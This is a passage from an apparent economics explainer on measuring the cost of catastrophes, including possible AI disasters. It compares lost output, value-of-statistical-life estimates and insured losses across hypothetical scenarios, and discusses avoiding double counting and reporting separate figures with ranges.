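- The software failure costs $100 billion of output, and insurers cover 5% of it. That is roughly in line with the higher estimates for the CrowdStrike outage.
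- The outbreak kills mostly retired people and lowers output by only $10 billion. Life insurers pay an average of $50,000 per death, counting victims who had no policy.
- In the pandemic and the collapse, life insurers owe an average of $100,000 per death. Other policies pay nothing, because business interruption cover normally requires physical damage.
- All insurers together can pay at most $1 trillion, about twice Verisk's worldwide 1-in-100 loss for natural disasters.

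| Disaster | Lost output | Deaths at $14.2 million each | What insurers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software failure: no deaths | $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| Outbreak: 100,000 deaths | $10 billion | $1.42 trillion | $5 billion |
| Pandemic: 1% of people die, and output is 10% lower for five years | $15 trillion | $49 trillion | $340 billion |
| Collapse: 10% of people die, and output halves for ten years | $141 trillion | $485 trillion | at most $1 trillion |
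| Extinction | $1,100 trillion | $4,850 trillion | $0 |

The pandemic costs $3.3 trillion of output a year, which comes to $15 trillion over five years after discounting. Extinction ends all future output, which is worth $33 trillion ÷ 0.03 = $1,100 trillion today.

### How the rankings change

The software failure causes ten times as much lost output as the outbreak. When deaths are counted too, the outbreak costs $1.43 trillion, about 14 times as much as the software failure.

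That second ranking holds under most approaches to the value of a statistical life (VSL). The outbreak remains the costlier event unless analysts value each death at less than $900,000. If they value life-years instead, using the $4.8 million calculated earlier for an 80-year-old, the deaths still come to $480 billion. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* has a base value of $5.5 million, which would put the deaths at $550 billion. Adjusting for average income across the world's population lowers the value to $2.7 million and the total to $270 billion.

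Insurers pay $5 billion each for the software failure and the outbreak, so a small change in the assumptions could change which ranks higher. If insurers covered only 2% of the losses from the software failure, they would pay $2 billion, and the outbreak would rank higher. Extinction ranks last on this measure because no insurers or beneficiaries would be left.

Accounting for probability can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the software failure has a 1-in-10 chance each year and the outbreak a 1-in-1,000 chance. The expected losses are then $10 billion and $1.4 billion a year, so preventing the software failure is worth more, even though the outbreak would be far worse if it happened.

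The ranking of the collapse's two parts also reverses when losses are measured in welfare instead of dollars. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption, the deaths of a tenth of the population cost the equivalent of 70% of a year's consumption in every year that follows, while halving everyone's consumption costs 50%. But in Martin and Pindyck's model, with a relative risk aversion of 2, the deaths lower welfare by 0.7 units a year and the halved consumption lowers it by 1 unit. Dollar totals therefore understate the economic side of the collapse while it lasts. The deaths probably still do more harm in the long run, because the losses from them continue after the economy recovers in ten years.

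### Where each measure stops working

Insured loss is the first of the three measures to stop reflecting how bad a disaster is. Each policy has a limit, and damage beyond that limit doesn't add to the insured loss. Insurers can also run out of money. The collapse would oblige life insurers to pay $3.4 trillion, but they could find at most $1 trillion, and probably less if their own investments had lost value. Beyond that point, the amount paid depends on how much money insurers have rather than on the severity of the disaster. Private insurers' capacity for AI catastrophes is much smaller, perhaps in the low tens of billions of dollars.

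The VSL fails when the risk to each person is large, however many people die in total. The pandemic kills 3.4 million people, but each person's chance of dying is only 1%. At that risk, the earlier model of one person's wealth stays within 5% of the VSL figure, so the $49 trillion is usable. In the collapse, the risk is 10%. The VSL gives a single figure of $485 trillion, but there is a choice to make between the $350 trillion that people would pay for their safety and the $810 trillion they would require as compensation.

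A national average can also hide a large risk to a small group. The outbreak kills 0.03% of Americans, but if all the victims were among a million care home residents, each resident would face a 10% risk, and the VSL would be as unreliable for them as it is for the whole population in the collapse.

Lost output can still be measured in much larger disasters, including the wartime collapses described earlier, but normal prices can make the losses look too small. Farms produce only about 1% of US output, so at normal prices a disaster that ended American farming for a year would cost about $330 billion, a little more than three software failures. If the country could not import enough food, people would starve and the price of the remaining food would soar. The $330 billion figure would then mean very little, because normal prices reflect what a little more or less food is worth to people who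 have plenty.

After an extinction there would be no prices, and the $1,100 trillion comes from a forecast of an economy that would no longer exist. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that inflation-adjusted output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. With a discount rate of 5%, future output is worth about $1,200 trillion if growth stays at 2.2% forever and $4,700 trillion if it stays at 4.3%. One quarter's growth is a poor basis for a permanent forecast, but the fourfold difference is nearly enough to close the gap with the VSL total.

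A five-year limit avoids this sensitivity but greatly understates the harm of extinction. GDP at risk would be about $151 trillion for extinction and $76 trillion for the collapse, so extinction would count as only twice as bad as a disaster that nine in ten people survived.

### Combining deaths and output without double counting

The VSL already includes what victims would have consumed, and the output lost in a disaster includes some of the same goods. An analyst who wants a total should therefore subtract the overlap:

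Combined loss = deaths × VSL + lost output − the victims' own lost consumption

The subtraction should cover the same years as the lost output. Suppose consumption is two-thirds of output, or $22 trillion a year, and each victim would have consumed the average amount. The victims make up 1% of the population, so the overlap is $0.22 trillion a year, or about $1 trillion over five years. The combined loss is $49 trillion + $15 trillion − $1 trillion = $63 trillion.

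The overlap is small here because five years of consumption are worth only about 2% of the VSL. It is larger when analysts add a victim's lifetime earnings. *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, shows how to avoid this double counting. NHTSA divided the official VSL at the time, $6.0 million, into $5.05 million for lost quality of life, $0.25 million for unpaid work at home, and the after-tax part of $0.79 million in lost market production. It then added the taxes on those earnings, plus other costs such as medical care, lawyers and property damage, for a total of $6.34 million per death. Adding all the economic costs to the full VSL would have given $7.29 million, 15% too high.

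FMCSA, the truck and bus regulator in the same department, appears to make that mistake. Its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) adds economic costs, including lost productivity, to the full VSL and describes no deduction for the overlap. It puts the cost of a fatal truck crash at $15.2 million in 2023 dollars, when the department's VSL was $13.2 million. Not all of the $2 million difference is double counting, since a fatal crash can also injure other people, damage property and hold up traffic.

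In Britain, by contrast, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* lists lost output separately from pain, grief and suffering. According to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, British officials use net output for a death and gross output for an injury. Net output is what a person would have produced minus what they would have consumed, so it measures the loss to everyone else. An injured person who can't work still consumes, which is a good reason for the different rules, although TRL treats them as a discrepancy.

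Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a figure includes something it leaves out. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, warns of both errors when people add health costs to the social cost of carbon. It advises checking what the existing estimate covers first. For an AI disaster, an estimate based on lost GDP normally leaves out the value of the deaths, while one based on a VSL leaves out the survivors' lost income.

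Insurance payments are transfers, so they stay out of the total. The formula doesn't work for extinction, because all the lost output would have supported the victims and their descendants. Adding $1,100 trillion to $4,850 trillion would count much of the same loss twice. Subtracting the victims' consumption wouldn't solve the problem, because analysts would still have to decide how much the descendants' lives are worth.

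### One total or several figures

The main argument for a single figure is that officials need to compare life-saving projects with ones that protect output. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Overview* asks analysts to put a money value on as many effects as possible "to allow a direct comparison between the costs and benefits". An effect with no dollar value can easily count as zero, as the EPA's critics warned.

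The Department for Transport is more cautious in *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2025), which calls cost-benefit analysis "only one element" of a wider appraisal. Analysts list the effects they can't value in a summary table alongside those they can. The guidance mentions weighting and scoring for the unvalued effects, but scores can also hide an exchange rate between deaths and money. An official who gives the same score to 100,000 deaths and to $100 billion of lost output has, perhaps without noticing, valued each death at $1 million.

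A total also doesn't show what kind of disaster caused the loss. A loss of $1.42 trillion could mean 100,000 deaths, or no deaths and the loss of 4.3% of the country's output for a year. The first disaster calls for vaccines and hospital beds, and the second for backup systems and emergency loans.

Publishing two totals without their components can also cause confusion. Claims Journal's *Agency Study* (2023) reported NHTSA's estimates that road crashes cost the United States $340 billion in 2019, or $1.37 trillion with lost quality of life. It described the larger figure as 1.6% of US output, but that was the share for the smaller figure, and the larger one was more than 6%.

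The best compromise is to report deaths, lost output and probability separately, each with a range, before giving a total. This is how it might look for the pandemic, using an illustrative probability and illustrative ranges.

| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3.4 million | 1 million to 10 million |
| Lost output over five years | $15 trillion | $5 trillion to $40 trillion |
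| Probability each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Combined loss if it happens | $63 trillion | $19 trillion to $180 trillion |
| Expected loss each year | $63 billion | $2 billion to $1.8 trillion |

The ends of the last two ranges assume that every input is low or every input is high, which is unlikely unless the same mistake affects all the inputs. The ranges are still more informative than the $63 billion alone, because they show that most of the uncertainty comes from the probability, where better evidence would help most.

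Analysts should also state the VSL, the discount rate, the period covered and the baseline. OHE asked health economists, climate scientists and others to agree on how to value the health effects of climate policy, and 46 of the 84 people it invited completed every qualifying round. OHE's *What is a life worth in climate policy?* reports that estimates become hard to compare when analysts don't say which value they chose, not simply when the values differ. The same is true of AI disasters. Readers can replace $14.2 million with another value if they know the number of deaths, but not if they have only the total.

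The number of deaths may not be enough when victims are very old or survivors are badly hurt. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Health and wellbeing approaches* (2026) recommends life-years when a safety measure changes life expectancy, and quality-adjusted life-years, which also reflect health, when it affects people's daily lives. If the outbreak's 100,000 victims had nine years left on average, the loss would be 900,000 life-years. This figure should appear beside the number of deaths, not replace it, since many people think an old person's death matters as much as anyone else's.

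Officials often don't need a total to make a decision. If one programme would prevent the software failure and another would prevent an equally likely outbreak, and both have the same cost and chance of success, officials only have to agree that preventing a death is worth more than $900,000. They don't have to choose between the British and American values.

Analysts can reasonably give a total for the software failure, the outbreak and the pandemic. For the collapse, they should give a range that shows both what people would pay and what compensation they would require. For extinction, they should report how far a policy would lower the probability and what that reduction is worth, rather than a total. If the risk is small to begin with, lowering it by one in a million is worth about $4.9 billion to the Americans alive today.
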